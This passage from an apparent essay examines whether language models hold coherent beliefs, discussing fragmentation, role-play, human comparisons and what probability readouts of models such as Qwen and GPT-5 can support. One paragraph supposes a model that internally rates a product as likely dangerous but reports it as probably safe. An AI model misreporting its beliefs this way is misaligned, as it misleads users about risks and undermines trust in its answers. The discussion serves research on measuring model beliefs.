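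A model's beliefs may also be fragmented, with different sets guiding its answers in different contexts. Similarly, a person may plan a dinner at home for Thursday while knowing, at work, that they will be traveling that day. In a model, one fragment might give a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the positive question draws on the first fragment and the negated question on the second, the answers are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1 even though each fragment is coherent.

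Herrmann and Levinstein similarly allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, which would give it beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. A model that needs a different probe direction for each kind of statement fits this description.

If fragmentation causes a contradiction, bringing the fragments together should reduce it. As this explanation predicts, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when the model answered all the questions in one prompt. But Jev's negation gap was still 0.064 when Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request. Jev may handle the questions in a request separately, so this result doesn't rule out fragmentation. Fragmentation has more trouble explaining why Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than one on almost every item. Each question would have to call up a fragment that favors the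 label it mentions, which is hard to distinguish from a simple bias toward "yes".

A model might also play different characters in response to different prompts. If it answers as an optimist in one conversation and a pessimist in another, its two forecasts need not contradict each other any more than two people's forecasts do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* considers whether beliefs belong to the model as a whole, to the model in one conversation, or to a character it adopts. In its experiments, a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its answers after a different piece of reasoning about the same case, but answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were generally better predictors. The model's beliefs were therefore similar across conversations, but not identical.

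Role-play is a more plausible explanation when the prompts differ in style or reveal the user's opinion. Adding "not" to an otherwise identical question is unlikely to call up a different character. Even when role-play explains a contradiction, a user who wanted to know about the world is still left with two incompatible answers.

### The comparison with people

People also give incoherent probabilities, but few would conclude that they have no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful, and that the same could be true of models. This is a strong objection to any sceptical argument that requires near-perfect coherence. GPT-5 made smaller errors than the human participants in the election task, so if those participants had credences, GPT-5's errors can't show that it had none.

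Beliefs are hard to measure in people too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* notes that researchers can't observe human beliefs directly, and that asking about a belief may change it. Researchers often judge a method of measuring beliefs by how well the reported beliefs predict what people do.

But the comparison with people doesn't show that models have beliefs. We have plenty of evidence that people do, apart from the probabilities they state, because they act in the physical world, want things and pursue plans over years. When someone gives incoherent probabilities, we conclude that something has gone wrong with beliefs we already have reason to attribute to them. For a model, the measurements are supposed to help establish whether it has beliefs at all.

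Some methods of eliciting beliefs work less well on models than on people. A researcher can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they think. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it anyway. Keeling and Street add that models learn to imitate human language, including how people express confidence. A model might therefore write "I'm 80 percent sure" without being in the kind of state that usually leads a person to say it.

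People can remember what they said and revise it when they notice a contradiction. A model that answers two questions in separate conversations usually has no record of its first answer when it gives the second, so its failure to reconcile them may reflect how researchers asked the questions. A person who noticed the conflict and kept both answers would be harder to excuse.

### Coherent answers without sincere beliefs

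Coherent answers don't show that a model believes what it says. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a product is dangerous, but reports a probability of 0.2 that it is dangerous and 0.8 that it is safe. These answers obey the negation rule, and the model could make all its other answers fit them. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition of credence fails for models that can lie, because it relies on what a model says when asked.

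A model can also be sincerely and consistently wrong, like the forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150 percent.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to probes on the grounds that many things besides belief are coherent, and the objection applies here too. For example, a model could answer every question about Sherlock Holmes's London consistently by tracking what is true in the stories, without believing that Holmes existed. Coherence across a wide range of sentences would not distinguish belief from truth in a fiction, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein also require that a representation be accurate and that the model use it.

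Coherent answers also don't have to come from a single set of beliefs. If a model samples its answers from several characters, each with coherent but different credences, the averaged credences can be coherent even though no character holds them. With some readouts, such as multiple-choice probabilities and sampling frequencies, the probabilities of the answers to a question add up to one by design.

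### What a single readout can support

Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its true beliefs. A researcher with only one readout can likewise report what the model answered, along with the exact prompt, the temperature, any rule for discarding tokens, and whether the model reasoned first. For token probabilities, the researcher should also state which words counted as "yes" and "no" and their total probability.

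Further claims about a model's beliefs need further evidence. For example, Qwen's first-token readout gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment".

| Claim about Qwen | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its average first-token probability for "the label is entailment" was 0.11 | The recorded probabilities and settings |
| Its answers about entailment are incoherent | The same readout for the negated statement, and repeated runs to measure noise |
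| Its beliefs about entailment are incoherent | The same contradiction in other readouts, other wordings and the model's choices |
| It has a particular credence that the label is entailment | Readouts that agree, success in predicting new choices, and evidence that an internal state affects both |

The data support the first two claims but not the others. As in the opening example, the two questions imply different credences, which here average 0.11 and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the estimate depends on the question. Averaging them to 0.345 would hide the disagreement, and Qwen's true credence, if it has one, may not lie between them.
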